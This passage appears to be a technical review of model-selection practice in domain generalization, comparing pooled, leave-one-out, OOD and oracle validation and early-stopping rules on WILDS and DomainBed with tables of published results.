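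WILDS selects models on OOD validation domains that are separate from the training and test domains. For Camelyon17, this means the deployer needs labels from a fourth hospital and must not train on them. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021), which compares this rule with pooled validation, describes the rule as simulating limited information from an environment closer to the deployment target. How close that environment is depends on the validation domain. Camelyon17's validation hospital has 34,904 patches, enough to estimate a model's accuracy there to about 0.2 points if the patches were independent, but the score still reflects only one hospital. iWildCam's validation score depends less on any one location because it covers 32 cameras.

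Leave-one-out needs no extra data, but on Camelyon17 it would take three runs per configuration, each on two hospitals, and then a final run on all three. With iWildCam's 243 training cameras, researchers would have to leave out groups of cameras rather than one at a time. The method assumes that training and test domains come from the same distribution over domains, so that performance on a held-out training domain predicts performance on a new one.

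Oracle selection needs labels from the test hospital itself.

### DomainBed's case for making the rule part of the method

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute much of the confusion about model selection to treating it as a matter of experimental design. They regard it as a learning problem at least as hard as fitting the model, since any model parameter could be called a hyperparameter. Like every learning problem, it requires an assumption about how the test data relate to the training data. CORAL and IRM make different assumptions, and nobody knows in advance which is correct for a new domain, or which selection rule goes with it. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore consider a method incomplete if it has no rule for choosing its hyperparameters.

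*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* recommends that the developers of a method specify how to select its model, and that researchers who use oracle selection say so and limit their access to the test domain. A method without a selection rule can still be worth studying with an oracle, as a step toward a complete method, but it should not be compared with baselines tuned without an oracle.

Without a limit on test-domain queries, researchers could train on the test domain. DomainBed allows 20 queries per algorithm, one for each configuration, and always uses the last checkpoint. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also mention adding random noise to each reported accuracy, an idea from differential privacy, so that researchers can reuse a validation set without overfitting to it.

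Lyu, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *A principled approach to model validation in domain generalization*, propose a rule of the kind the first recommendation asks for. Many methods train a network to reduce both its classification error and the differences between domains, but researchers then select the model by classification error alone. Lyu and colleagues prove that the two quantities can't both be minimized at once, and argue that validation should consider both.

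Researchers should apply a new selection rule like this to ERM too, just as they should with a new augmentation. They can measure how much ERM's features differ between domains, so applying the rule to ERM's runs takes almost no extra work.

DomainBed compares pooled, leave-one-out and oracle selection on seven image datasets. The table gives average test accuracy for the four methods in the WILDS baselines, with averages that exclude Colored MNIST in brackets.

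| Method | Pooled | Leave-one-out | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 67.0 (69.5) | 63.8 (68.7) | 68.9 (70.7) |
| CORAL | 67.2 (69.8) | 63.9 (69.6) | 69.1 (71.0) |
| Group DRO | 65.5 (67.8) | 61.8 (66.8) | 68.4 (69.6) |
| IRM | 66.0 (68.4) | 62.9 (67.3) | 69.2 (69.0) |

Most of the drop in accuracy from pooled to leave-one-out validation comes from one artificial dataset, Colored MNIST, where ERM fell from 52.0% to 34.2%. Without that dataset, ERM's overall drop shrinks from 3.2 points to 0.8. Colored MNIST has three domains, and in one of them the link between a digit's colour and its label is reversed. With one domain held back for testing, each leave-one-out run trains on one of the remaining two and validates on the other, which may have the reversed link. Leave-one-out would then favour configurations that learn little about colour, even if the test domain has the usual link. This probably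 explains the drop.

Results on the same dataset, Colored MNIST, show how much oracle selection can inflate a method's score. With oracle selection, IRM scored 70.2% and ERM 58.5%. With pooled validation, they scored 51.8% and 52.0%, so IRM's lead of almost twelve points depended entirely on access to test labels.

On more natural data, the gain from oracle selection varies a lot. It raised ERM's accuracy from 47.2% to 52.7% on Terra Incognita, the camera-trap dataset, but only from 41.2% to 41.6% on DomainNet. These figures aren't upper limits, because the oracle in DomainBed couldn't choose among checkpoints. On Office-Home, ERM scored slightly lower with the oracle (67.1%) than with pooled validation (67.5%).

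### The evidence from WILDS

Koh and colleagues tuned ERM with both kinds of validation data on six datasets and got the opposite result to DomainBed's. The numbers in brackets are standard deviations across replicates.

| Dataset | OOD score, tuned on ID data | OOD score, tuned on OOD data | ID score, tuned on ID data | ID score, tuned on OOD data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 29.8 (0.6) | 31.0 (1.3) | 47.2 (2.0) | 47.0 (1.4) |
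| Camelyon17 | 65.8 (4.9) | 70.3 (6.4) | 98.7 (0.1) | 93.2 (5.2) |
| FMoW | 31.9 (0.8) | 32.8 (0.5) | 58.0 (0.5) | 57.4 (0.2) |
| PovertyMap | 0.46 (0.06) | 0.46 (0.07) | 0.65 (0.03) | 0.62 (0.04) |
| Amazon | 53.8 (0.8) | 53.8 (0.8) | 72.0 (0.0) | 71.9 (0.1) |
| Py150 | 67.9 (0.1) | 67.9 (0.1) | 75.6 (0.0) | 75.4 (0.4) |

(The FMoW and PovertyMap scores differ slightly from those in the 2021 baseline table. The comparison leaves out OGB-MolPCBA, RxRx1 and GlobalWheat, which have no separate ID validation set, and CivilComments, whose validation set already has the same distribution as its training set.)

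OOD validation did better on three datasets and equally well on the other three, but the gains are uncertain and the spreads overlap. On Camelyon17, the 4.5-point difference is about 1.8 standard errors over ten seeds, treating the two sets of runs as independent. The differences on iWildCam and FMoW are about 1.5 and 1.7 standard errors, and with three seeds the standard errors are themselves rough estimates. None of these standard errors include the variation between searches. Since OOD validation did worse on none of the datasets, it probably has a small advantage for ERM on WILDS. The comparison doesn't cover CORAL, IRM or Group DRO.

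On Camelyon17, OOD selection also lowered accuracy at the training hospitals from 98.7% to 93.2% and raised the standard deviation from 0.1 to 5.2 points. A hospital group that wants one model for both its existing sites and a new one may not want to make that trade-off.

### Why the two benchmarks disagree

Koh and colleagues suggest that WILDS may favour OOD validation because its datasets tend to have many more domains than DomainBed's, which have a few that can be very different, such as cartoons and photographs. They also mention differences in procedure.

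The number of domains doesn't explain the pattern within WILDS. Camelyon17, with three training hospitals and one validation hospital, had the largest gain from OOD validation. Amazon and Py150 had none, although Amazon has 1,334 validation reviewers and Py150 has 261 validation repositories. More validation domains should make the OOD score more reliable, but that helps only if the ID score ranks the configurations badly. It may well rank them badly on Camelyon17, because ERM reaches nearly 99% accuracy at the training hospitals, which leaves little room for ID scores to differ.

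Large differences between domains can't be the whole explanation either. Terra Incognita consists entirely of camera-trap photographs, much like iWildCam, yet leave-one-out did worse than pooled validation there for eight of DomainBed's nine algorithms. ERM scored 46.2% with leave-one-out and 47.2% with pooled validation. (CORAL was the exception, at 48.1% and 46.4%.)

The difference in procedure looks more important. WILDS tests the same model that it scored on the validation hospital. In DomainBed, leave-one-out scores models trained on fewer domains, then retrains the chosen configuration from scratch on all the training domains. On a dataset with four domains, one of which is reserved for testing, the scored models train on two domains and the final model trains on three. The best regularization or learning rate for two domains may not be the best for three, so leave-one-out can choose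 badly even if the domain left out closely resembles the test domain. DomainBed's result is therefore evidence against leave-one-out, but much weaker evidence about the WILDS rule.

WILDS has its own bias toward the OOD rule, which gets extra labeled data for validation without giving up any training data. A deployer with labels from four hospitals could train on all four and use pooled validation, or train on three and keep the fourth for selection. Koh and colleagues compared the two rules with the same three training hospitals, which is right for a benchmark with fixed splits but doesn't show whether the fourth hospital's labels are more useful for validation or for training.

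### A leave-one-out rule tested on new datasets

In *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, Zaveri (2026) tested whether leave-one-out just needs a better formula than a plain average. He developed a selection rule on two datasets, froze it, and then tried it on two others. This unusual safeguard is necessary because even a rule that doesn't use the test domain to pick a configuration may have been designed using test results from the same benchmark.

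He began with a preliminary study on PACS and on product reviews from four categories. Each search tried 100 configurations and chose one either by pooled validation or by a leave-one-out score that weighted the average over domains and the worst domain equally. He measured balanced accuracy, which is the share of examples a model gets right in each class, averaged over classes. When particle swarm optimization, a search algorithm, proposed the configurations, the leave-one-out score changed target accuracy by −0.12 points on PACS (95% interval −1.03 to +0.83) and by −0.34 points on the reviews (−0.65 to −0.05). It brought no reliable gain, even though with three training domains it needed three fits per candidate where pooled validation needed one.

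For the main study, Zaveri gave both rules the same 64 configurations for each target domain. He measured how all 64 performed on every target in Office-Home and in VLCS, a collection of photographs from four older datasets. Leave-one-out scores tracked target accuracy better than pooled scores on Office-Home (a rank correlation of 0.98 for the plain average, against 0.94) but worse on VLCS (0.67 against 0.81). The configurations chosen by pooled validation fell an average of 0.9 points short of the best of the 64, compared with 2.1 points for plain leave-one-out. A score can identify the bad configurations and still misrank the best few, which are the only ones that matter for the final choice.

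These results led him to combine the two scores. His rule keeps the 16 configurations with the best pooled scores and then picks the one with the highest value of

$$R(c)=\underset{\text{seeds}}{\text{average}}\Big[\operatorname*{mean}_{d\in D}A_d(c;D\setminus d)-\operatorname*{SD}_{d\in D}A_d(c;D\setminus d)\Big].$$

The second term penalizes a configuration that does well on some left-out domains and badly on others. Zaveri fixed the rule before training anything on Terra Incognita or SVIRO, a set of computer-generated images of rear seats in ten car models. The two datasets supplied 14 new target domains. He trained each selected configuration with five seeds and weighted the datasets equally.

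The new rule scored 0.097 points higher than pooled validation, with a 95% interval from −0.685 to +0.960. It did better on five targets and worse on nine. It gained 0.44 points on Terra Incognita and lost 0.25 on SVIRO, so the sign of the overall result depends on the weighting, and counting all 14 targets equally would give −0.05. Results on individual targets ranged from a gain of 2.7 points at one camera location to a loss of 4.3 points on the BMW X5.

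All 14 chosen configurations had a better leave-one-out score than the pooled choice, as the rule guarantees, but only five did better on the target. Training noise explains some of this mismatch, since on 11 of the 14 targets, the better of the two configurations varied by seed.

Afterwards, Zaveri compared nine variants against pooled validation on all four datasets, and none met his criteria for another test. He also selected a rule on three datasets and applied it to the fourth, which did 0.43 points worse than pooled validation on average. So even a rule that has worked on several benchmarks may not work on the next, and a team that uses WILDS test scores to design a rule should test it on other data.

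The extra scoring also multiplied the number of fits by 2.8. Across the 14 targets, pooled validation took 2,688 fits, and the leave-one-out stage added 4,896. With the same total, pooled validation could have searched about 180 configurations instead of 64. Zaveri didn't compare leave-one-out with that larger search, although doing so would be the fairest way to measure its benefit.

His interval allows a gain of almost a point, so the result doesn't show that the two rules are equally good. It also comes from short runs of 200 updates, with most of a small pretrained network frozen, and balanced accuracy on Terra Incognita was only 20% to 31%. He didn't test the WILDS rule, which uses a separate domain and no stand-in models. Still, his result and DomainBed's together make leave-one-out hard to justify on Camelyon17, where each stand-in would train on only two hospitals.

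### Domain information that reaches ERM

ERM's loss ignores domain labels, but model selection for ERM on WILDS still uses them. In Camelyon17, the labels are used to hold out a separate hospital for validation, and accuracy on that hospital's data guides the choice of learning rate and epoch. On FMoW and Amazon, the validation score itself also depends on domain labels, because it is the accuracy in the worst region for FMoW and for the 10th-percentile reviewer for Amazon.

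Koh and colleagues call this use of domain information implicit and mild. The search for ERM on Camelyon17 produced 45 candidate models, and choosing one of them can convey at most $\log_2 45\approx5.5$ bits of information about the validation hospital, whereas CORAL uses domain labels at every update. But 5.5 bits can be enough to avoid a bad model, and the difference between 65.8% and 70.3% may be an example.

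ERM should get the same validation domains as every other method. The comparison then shows whether CORAL's use of domain labels in training adds anything for someone who already uses them for selection. For someone without domain labels, the ID-tuned ERM score is more realistic. Researchers can report both ERM scores without more training if they saved the checkpoints and scored them on both validation sets.

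Model selection under subpopulation shift is also disputed. *WOODS* (2022), a time-series benchmark, calls selection much simpler in this setting because access to the domains is not restricted. In CivilComments, for instance, the validation and test sets contain the same demographic groups, so one can select the model with the highest worst-group validation accuracy.

Doing so requires a group label for every validation comment, but some methods are presented as not needing group labels. Yu and colleagues argue that selecting models by worst-group accuracy should count as oracle selection for these methods. They cite Idrissi and others, who found that selecting by average accuracy instead can make results significantly worse. This is easy to believe on CivilComments, where ERM got 92% accuracy on average and under 60% on its worst group. Two configurations could have almost the same average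 accuracy but very different worst-group accuracies.

"Oracle" seems too strong a word, since the labels come from the validation set and the test set is not used. Needing group labels only for validation is also a practical advantage. CivilComments has 45,180 validation comments and 269,038 training comments, so such a method would avoid about six-sevenths of the labelling that Group DRO requires. The objection to the claim is still sound, because a method that needs 45,180 group labels to choose its settings does need group labels. A paper should either say so or select by average accuracy. If the labels are used, they should also be used to select the ERM baseline.

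### For and against oracle selection

Yu and colleagues treat oracle selection as a leak of test information and have tried to measure it. They trained models on three domains of DomainNet or of NICO++, a set of photographs grouped by background, and tested them on the other three. They compared the configuration they selected by pooled validation with the one that had the highest test accuracy. When they chose a configuration separately for each test domain, the oracle's advantage ranged from 0.07 to 1.26 points, depending on the dataset and the three test domains. When they chose a single configuration for all three, the advantage fell to between 0.04 and 0.72 points.

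Part of this advantage is probably luck rather than better selection, because the oracle picks the highest test score and then reports that same score, which chance errors tend to inflate. DomainBed reduces this effect by selecting on 20% of the test domain and evaluating on the other 80%. Either way, one point is large compared with the 0.2-point difference between the averages of ERM and CORAL.

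Banning oracle selection doesn't entirely remove the leak. Yu and colleagues point out that researchers can use their knowledge of what works on the test domain to narrow the search space in advance, and still follow the official rule. They recommend testing each model on several domains, since it is harder to tailor one configuration to all of them. By that reasoning, Camelyon17 is among the WILDS datasets most exposed to this leak because it has only one test hospital, while on iWildCam the same configuration has to work for 48 cameras.

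The argument for oracle selection is that deployers often have some data from the target domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't accept oracle results as a valid benchmark, but they acknowledge in their closing discussion that the easiest way to classify cartoons in practice would be to collect a small labelled set of them. A hospital could often do the same by asking a pathologist to label a few slides before it relies on a model.

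For its real-world datasets, *WOODS* uses a compromise called oracle train-domain validation, which it describes as more pragmatic. The rule holds out part of each training domain for validation and queries the test domain only once per training run. Presumably, the held-out data are used to select the checkpoint and the test domain is used to select the configuration.

Other researchers use the oracle mainly because earlier papers did. *Moment Alignment* (Chen, Si and colleagues, 2025) follows the paper that introduced Fishr in selecting models with held-out data from the test domain, and it reports the results for pooled validation in an appendix. Its method, CMA, makes the gradients and curvature of the loss similar across domains. CMA averaged 71.5% on five datasets, against 69.2% for ERM. All the methods had the same access to test labels, so the comparison is even in that respect. But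 CMA's largest gain, 8.0 points, was on Colored MNIST, where IRM's lead in DomainBed disappeared without the oracle. On the other four datasets, CMA's average lead was only 1.0 point.

A deployer who has labels from the target domain can also train on them, which weakens the argument from practice. On Camelyon17, moving a single slide from the test hospital into the training set raised accuracy on that hospital's remaining slides by about twelve points, far more than ERM gained from better validation data.

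Selection also requires many labels. Suppose two models differ by 2 points in accuracy, and exactly one of them is right on 10% of patches. With $n$ independent labelled patches, the standard error of the measured difference is about $\sqrt{0.1/n}$, so the difference reaches two standard errors at roughly 1,000 patches. Patches from the same slide resemble each other, so the number needed is higher. That many patches labelled by a pathologist would also make a useful training set.

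A benchmark for people who have some target data when they deploy a model should therefore give every method the same small set of labeled target examples, to use for training, model selection or both. The baseline would then be ERM fine-tuned on those examples, which is harder to beat than ERM that uses them only to choose a learning rate.

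## Stopping training at the best validation epoch

Researchers use validation data to choose the epoch as well as the configuration, because the last checkpoint of a run does not always perform best on data from a new hospital.

Let $V(c,e)$ be the OOD validation score of configuration $c$ after epoch $e$, measured with the dataset's official metric. Koh and colleagues select a model in three steps:

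1. Train configuration $c$ and compute $V(c,e)$ after each epoch.
2. Keep the checkpoint from its best epoch, $e^*(c)=\arg\max_e V(c,e)$.
3. Do the same for every configuration, then choose $c^*=\arg\max_c V\big(c,e^*(c)\big)$.

The term "early stopping" is a little misleading here, because training can run to the end before the choice is made. The procedure is to take the highest validation score among all configurations and epochs, which for ERM on Camelyon17 is the highest of 45 scores.

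### Every scored checkpoint is another trial

Scoring more checkpoints raises the expected best score, as does running more tuning trials. If two methods each try ten configurations and save one checkpoint per epoch, but one trains for 20 epochs and the other for five, the first has 200 candidate models and the second has 50. Scoring a run every 200 steps instead of every 1,000 gives it five times as many candidates. A table that reports only the number of trials leaves out both differences.

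Neighbouring checkpoints have similar weights, so their scores are correlated and an extra checkpoint adds less than an extra trial would. For three checkpoints the effect has an exact formula. If their scores are jointly normal with the same mean, standard deviation $\sigma$ and correlations $r_{ij}$, the best of the three exceeds the mean by an expected

$$\frac{\sigma}{2\sqrt{\pi}}\left(\sqrt{1-r_{12}}+\sqrt{1-r_{13}}+\sqrt{1-r_{23}}\right).$$

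If validation accuracy has stopped improving and fluctuates normally around a fixed mean, the higher accuracy of two checkpoints exceeds that mean by $\sigma\sqrt{(1-r_{12})/\pi}$ on average, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the fluctuations and $r_{12}$ is the correlation between the two accuracies. Suppose $\sigma$ is 2 points and the correlation is 0.71 between checkpoints half an epoch apart, 0.5 at one epoch and 0.25 at two.

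| Checkpoints scored | Expected gain of the best one |
|---|---|
| After each of two epochs | 0.8 points |
| The same two, plus one halfway between | 1.0 points |
| After each of three epochs | 1.3 points |
| Three unrelated checkpoints | 1.7 points |

Training for another epoch helps more than evaluating checkpoints more often, because the checkpoint it adds differs more from the others. Choosing the best of three checkpoints from successive epochs gains only slightly more than choosing the best of two unrelated checkpoints, which would gain 1.1 points.

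These gains are in validation score, and the test score rises with them only to the extent that scores at the two hospitals fluctuate together. If the fluctuations are unrelated, extra checkpoints can still do harm in the third step, because a configuration with an unstable validation score is more likely to produce one very high value. Suppose configuration A averages 85% at the validation hospital with a standard deviation of 0.5 points between epochs, while B averages 84.5% with a standard deviation of 2. Over five unrelated checkpoints, A's expected best score is 85.6% and B's is 86.8%, so B will usually be selected even though A is better on average.

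In WILDS 2.0, ERM probably benefited from having more checkpoints to choose from. Methods that used unlabelled data trained for fewer epochs, and models were scored once per epoch, so ERM had up to five times as many checkpoints on Camelyon17. On Amazon, a run with the highest ratio of unlabelled data lasted only one epoch, so it had only one checkpoint.

Checkpoints from the same training run often have nearly equal validation accuracy. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization*, trained 540 networks with five methods, including ERM, CORAL, IRM and Group DRO, and saved 51 checkpoints from each. On average, 3.9 checkpoints per run were within half a point of the best validation accuracy, and 9.7 were within one point. On PACS, the checkpoint with the highest validation accuracy averaged 80.7% on the unseen domain, while a random choice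 from those within half a point averaged 80.4%. This 0.3-point difference could be due to chance.

### Why the chosen epoch can be wrong for the test domain

A validation set can mislead because it is small, but on Camelyon17 this is a minor problem. Liu and colleagues derive a bound on the sampling error of all the checkpoints in a run together. For a single validation domain with $n$ independent examples and $T$ candidate models, it implies that with probability at least $1-\alpha$, every measured accuracy is within

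$$100\sqrt{\frac{\log(2T/\alpha)}{2n}}$$

percentage points of the model's true accuracy in that domain. With 34,904 patches, 45 candidates and $\alpha=0.05$, this comes to 1.0 point. Ten times as many candidates would raise it only to 1.2. (Patches from the same slide are not independent, so the real error is larger.)

The bound does not apply to accuracy at another hospital. During training, a network might rely increasingly on a colour that marks tumour at the training hospitals. If the validation hospital's stain is similar, validation accuracy keeps rising while accuracy at a hospital with a different stain falls. A larger validation set from the same hospital would identify the best epoch for that hospital more precisely, but that epoch would still be wrong for the hospital with the different stain.

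No selection rule can rule this out completely. Liu and colleagues prove that if two checkpoints, A and B, give different predictions for some input, no rule that uses only source data can guarantee choosing the most accurate checkpoint for every possible target domain. The proof uses two target domains that both consist of this one input. In the first, the input's label is what A predicts, and in the second, it is what B predicts. The best checkpoints for the first domain are all wrong on the second, but the source data is the same in both cases, so the rule's choice can't depend on which domain is the target. The argument also applies to a rule that uses a separate validation hospital.

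Real hospitals don't differ in such arbitrary ways, so the theorem doesn't establish how often validation works in practice. But it supports Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's view that every selection rule depends on an assumption about the test domain.

### What Irie and colleagues found on iWildCam and FMoW

*Improving Baselines in the Wild* (Irie, Schlag and colleagues, 2021) tested these choices on two WILDS datasets using the official ERM code, which scored each run once per epoch. Scoring iWildCam runs every 1,000 steps instead raised the best OOD validation accuracy from 64.7% to 66.6% and the best macro F1 from 36.2 to 38.3. Some of this increase is automatic, since the highest of many scores tends to exceed the highest of a few.

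They also kept a separate best checkpoint for each metric. The iWildCam checkpoints with the best validation accuracy averaged 66.6% accuracy and a macro F1 of 36.6. Those with the best validation macro F1 averaged 64.1% accuracy and a macro F1 of 38.3. A paper that selects checkpoints by accuracy can therefore appear 2.5 points more accurate than one that selects by macro F1, even if the training runs are the same.

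For ranking methods, it seems better to select one checkpoint by the official metric and report every other metric from that checkpoint. Irie and colleagues recommend selecting a separate checkpoint for each metric. This treats methods equally, but the best scores on the two metrics then come from different models, and an ecologist can deploy only one.

The advantage in validation accuracy disappeared on the test cameras, where the checkpoints chosen by accuracy scored 68.6% and those chosen by macro F1 scored 69.0%. Koh and colleagues' original ERM models had a validation accuracy of only 62.7% but a test accuracy of 71.6%, higher than both (though with a standard deviation of 2.5 points over three seeds).

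Irie and colleagues conclude that validation and test performance are only weakly correlated on iWildCam, which leaves developers without a reliable guide. But they base this on a few comparisons and don't report a correlation coefficient. Koh and colleagues consider the OOD validation sets a generally good guide to test performance. Both could be right if validation scores distinguish bad models from good ones but misrank the good ones, as in Zaveri's experiments.

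The distribution of species may be part of the reason. iWildCam has 182 classes, but no camera recorded more than 24 of them, and half the cameras recorded fewer than five. The 32 validation cameras and 48 test cameras can therefore record quite different species. An epoch that improves the model on impala may not improve it on a set of cameras that rarely record them.

Irie and colleagues improved the FMoW baseline with small changes to training. The table shows worst-region accuracy for checkpoints selected by the same metric, with standard deviations over three runs in brackets.

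| Method | Batch size | Learning rate | Scored every | OOD validation | OOD test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, published baseline | 64 | 0.0001 | Epoch | 48.9 (0.6) | 32.3 (1.3) |
| ERM, rerun | 64 | 0.0001 | 1,000 steps | 50.2 (1.2) | 31.4 (0.9) |
| ERM | 32 | 0.0001 | 1,000 steps | 51.0 (0.9) | 33.6 (1.6) |
| ERM | 20 | 0.0001 | 1,000 steps | 52.4 (0.8) | 34.4 (0.3) |
| ERM | 20 | 0.0003 | 200 steps | 52.5 (1.0) | 34.8 (1.5) |
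| Fish | – | – | – | 49.5 (2.3) | 34.6 (0.2) |

In the rerun, validation accuracy was 1.3 points above the published baseline, but test accuracy was 0.9 points below it. Here too, higher validation accuracy did not lead to higher test accuracy, although the 0.9-point drop could easily be seed noise.

Reducing the batch size from 64 to 20 added 3.0 points on the test set. With the same number of epochs, the smaller batch also gives 3.2 times as many updates, and so 3.2 times as many checkpoints to choose from. A luckier choice among more checkpoints probably isn't the main reason for the gain, because it would raise the validation score more than the test score, and the validation score rose by only 2.2 points.

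The last change, a higher learning rate together with five times as many checkpoints, is harder to interpret. It raised worst-region test accuracy by only 0.4 points, well within the seed noise. Total accuracy, over all regions, rose from 52.5% to 55.6%, a clear gain, but one can't tell how much of it came from the learning rate.

With these changes, ERM matched Fish, a method designed for domain shifts, so Fish's lead over the published baseline is no larger than the gain possible from ordinary tuning. The result doesn't show that the two methods are equally good, because Fish might also have improved with smaller batches and more frequent scoring.

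### Methods that depend on early stopping

Group DRO gives more weight to the training domain with the highest loss, but this has little effect once the network fits every training domain almost perfectly, because all the gradients are then tiny. With cross-entropy loss, the gradient with respect to the output for an example's true class is $p_y-1$, where $p_y$ is the probability that the network assigns to that class. At $p_y=0.6$ the gradient is −0.4, and at $p_y=0.999$ it is −0.001. Even with ten times the weight, the second example contributes only −0.01, far less than the first does without extra weight.

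The weights also nearly stop changing. At the default step size of 0.01, the relative weight of two hospitals with losses of 0.6 and 0.2 shifts by 0.4% per step. When the losses fall to 0.002 and 0.001, it shifts by 0.001% per step.

The network may still be wrong on many new examples from the group it performs worst on, but the training loss no longer reflects these errors. Koh and colleagues therefore say that reweighting methods such as Group DRO work only while the training loss has not vanished, and they use early stopping to keep it from vanishing.

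Always keeping the last checkpoint could therefore make Group DRO look bad just because the runs were too long. Validating once per epoch could also be too infrequent if the network fits most of the training data within the first epoch or two. A paper can help readers judge whether the chosen checkpoint came too late by reporting each domain's training loss at that point. If all these losses are close to zero, Group DRO had probably stopped having much effect some time earlier.

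### Reporting the best test epoch

Reporting the highest test accuracy across all epochs is oracle selection of the checkpoint, even if the researchers chose every hyperparameter on validation data.

Napoli and Borin provide the largest recent measurement of how much choosing a checkpoint by its target-domain accuracy can inflate results. They trained models to recognize activities such as walking and climbing stairs from smartphone sensors, in 410,400 runs of 10,000 steps each, and scored each run every 100 steps. For each run, they compared the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy in the training domains with the one with the best accuracy in the target domain. The table gives mean gains over plain ERM, in percentage points, for leading configurations that changed one, two or three parts of the training pipeline (the starting weights, the architecture and the training objective).

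| Shift | Parts changed | Checkpoint chosen by validation | Best checkpoint on the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| New dataset | 1 | +0.8 | +1.4 |
| New dataset | 2 | +2.5 | +3.5 |
| New dataset | 3 | +2.3 | +4.3 |
| New phone position | 1 | +1.4 | +3.4 |
| New phone position | 2 | +2.1 | +6.5 |
| New phone position | 3 | +2.0 | +7.6 |

When three parts are changed and the phone position is new, choosing the checkpoint on the target domain raises the gain from 2.0 points to 7.6. Someone who chose a new method's checkpoint this way but compared it with a validation-selected ERM would report nearly four times the real improvement.

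Comparing every method at its best test epoch is still unfair, because some methods gain more from this selection than others. Changing three parts looks better than changing two for both kinds of shift with target-selected checkpoints, but slightly worse with validation-selected ones. On ResNet-SE-5, one of the four networks, the three-part configurations averaged 2.8 points above ERM on new datasets with target-selected checkpoints and 1.0 point below it with validation-selected ones.

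Napoli and Borin think the gap shows that good checkpoints exist but current selection rules miss them. That probably explains much of the gap, but some of it is luck, because it is measured from the best of 100 target scores. They studied activity recognition with validation data from the training domains, so their figures may not apply to WILDS, where the validation data come from new domains.

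A reader can check a paper's text, plots and code for signs that it reported results from the best test epoch. The paper should say which split was used to choose the checkpoint and give the chosen model's validation score. If it plots test accuracy by epoch, the number in the results table should match the curve at the best validation epoch. If the number instead matches the peak of the test curve in every run, that is strong evidence of best-test-epoch reporting. In released code, the score used to decide when to overwrite the saved model should come from the validation set.

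An unusually small spread between seeds is a weaker clue that the epoch was chosen by test score. The highest of ten independent, normally distributed scores has a standard deviation about 40% below that of a single score, so taking the best test epoch tends to make results look more stable as well as better. But a method can also be stable for legitimate reasons. The most conclusive check is to apply the stated rule to a log of validation and test scores for every checkpoint and see whether it gives the published number.

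### Fixed lengths and equal schedules

Researchers can avoid choosing among epochs by training for a fixed number of epochs and keeping the last checkpoint. That number becomes another hyperparameter, which they should tune for each method within its budget.

With an equal evaluation schedule, researchers can still use early stopping, but they choose from the same number of checkpoints for every method. They could score each run at 20 evenly spaced points in its training time, however many epochs that covers. The recent large studies come close to this. Liu and colleagues scored every method at the same 51 steps, and Napoli and Borin scored all of theirs every 100 steps. Scoring also takes time, so a budget in GPU-hours should include it.

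Validating every method on the same schedule still favours methods with unstable scores, because their scores reach higher peaks. Averaging the validation score over a few neighbouring checkpoints before choosing the highest would reduce this advantage, but it could miss a short period of good performance.

### Patience rules

A patience rule ends training once the validation score has not improved for a set number of epochs. This saves compute, but a temporary plateau can end a run before its best epoch.

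Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *Don't stop me now*, measured how much this lowers test scores on 26 tabular datasets and two image datasets. They trained every network to the end, recorded its scores, and worked out where a patience of 20 epochs would have stopped it. For each run, they calculated how far the chosen checkpoint's test score fell below the best test score in the full run, as a percentage of that best score. For networks trained with cross-entropy, the table gives the 95th percentile of this shortfall, which only one run in twenty exceeded.

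| Data and test metric | Chosen by the metric: full run | With patience | Chosen by cross-entropy: full run | With patience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images, accuracy | 1.8% | 3.0% | 18.3% | 18.3% |
| Images, macro F1 | 2.1% | 2.1% | 21.0% | 21.0% |
| Tabular, accuracy | 10.4% | 19.8% | 12.5% | 17.1% |
| Tabular, macro F1 | 17.1% | 43.4% | 31.2% | 33.5% |

When the full run was available, choosing the epoch by the test metric did better than choosing it by cross-entropy in all four rows. This supports the WILDS rule, which also uses the official metric. Cross-entropy can rise while accuracy is still improving because the model has become confidently wrong on a few examples, so the epoch with the lowest loss may come too early.

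With patience, the order reversed on the tabular data, probably because accuracy and F1 change only when a prediction flips. A network's loss can fall for 20 epochs without enough validation predictions flipping to beat its best accuracy or F1. Apicella and colleagues suggest studying rules that use one measure to stop training and another to choose the checkpoint.

These experiments had no distribution shift, and a patience of 20 epochs was very short for tabular runs that lasted up to 20,000 epochs. On Camelyon17, where the original runs lasted five epochs, the same patience would never have stopped a run early. Still, a patience rule trains methods for different numbers of epochs depending on how bumpy their validation curves are, which is a poor basis for a comparison. Researchers with enough compute can avoid this problem by running every method to the end of its time budget.

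### Choosing among near-ties

Several checkpoints often have almost the same validation accuracy, so one could choose between them by another criterion. Liu and colleagues tested a rule that picks the checkpoint with the most reliable probabilities among those within half a point of the best validation accuracy. They measured reliability by cross-entropy loss and calibration error, which is low if, for example, predictions made with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time.

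In 360 runs on OfficeHome and Terra Incognita, stopping at the best validation epoch slightly improved the predicted probabilities on the unseen domain. Accuracy rose by 0.21 points on average, with a 95% interval from −0.06 to +0.50. The effect varied a good deal between runs. In a larger set of 540 runs that included PACS, 76 lost at least one point of accuracy.

The accuracy requirement was essential. Without it, selecting by calibration error on OfficeHome picked the untrained network in about 95% of runs, with an accuracy of around 2%. An untrained network can be well calibrated because its confidence and accuracy are both low.

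They also tried choosing the checkpoint by leave-one-out validation, using ERM and a related method, VREx. In all four combinations of method and dataset, this gave slightly lower accuracy than ordinary validation on the training domains, though the predicted probabilities improved. This agrees with earlier evidence that leave-one-out scoring requires extra training runs but improves accuracy little or not at all.

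### Averaging the weights

Instead of picking one checkpoint, researchers can average the weights of many. If $\theta_t$ are the weights at step $t$, the averaged network has weights

$$\bar\theta=\frac1{b-a+1}\sum_{t=a}^{b}\theta_t .$$

SWAD, which Cha and others introduced in 2021, averages the network's weights from the point in training when the validation loss stops falling until it has clearly started to rise. This produces a single network, so predictions take no longer than with one checkpoint. The final network also depends less on one lucky validation score, because each checkpoint contributes only a small share of its weights.

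In 180 runs on OfficeHome, Liu and colleagues compared a simplified SWAD, which averages only the saved checkpoints, with selecting the checkpoint that had the best validation accuracy. Averaging reached 62.6% on the unseen domains, against 60.9% for the selected checkpoint. This was a gain of 1.8 points, compared with 0.1 points from their own reliability rule in the same experiment.

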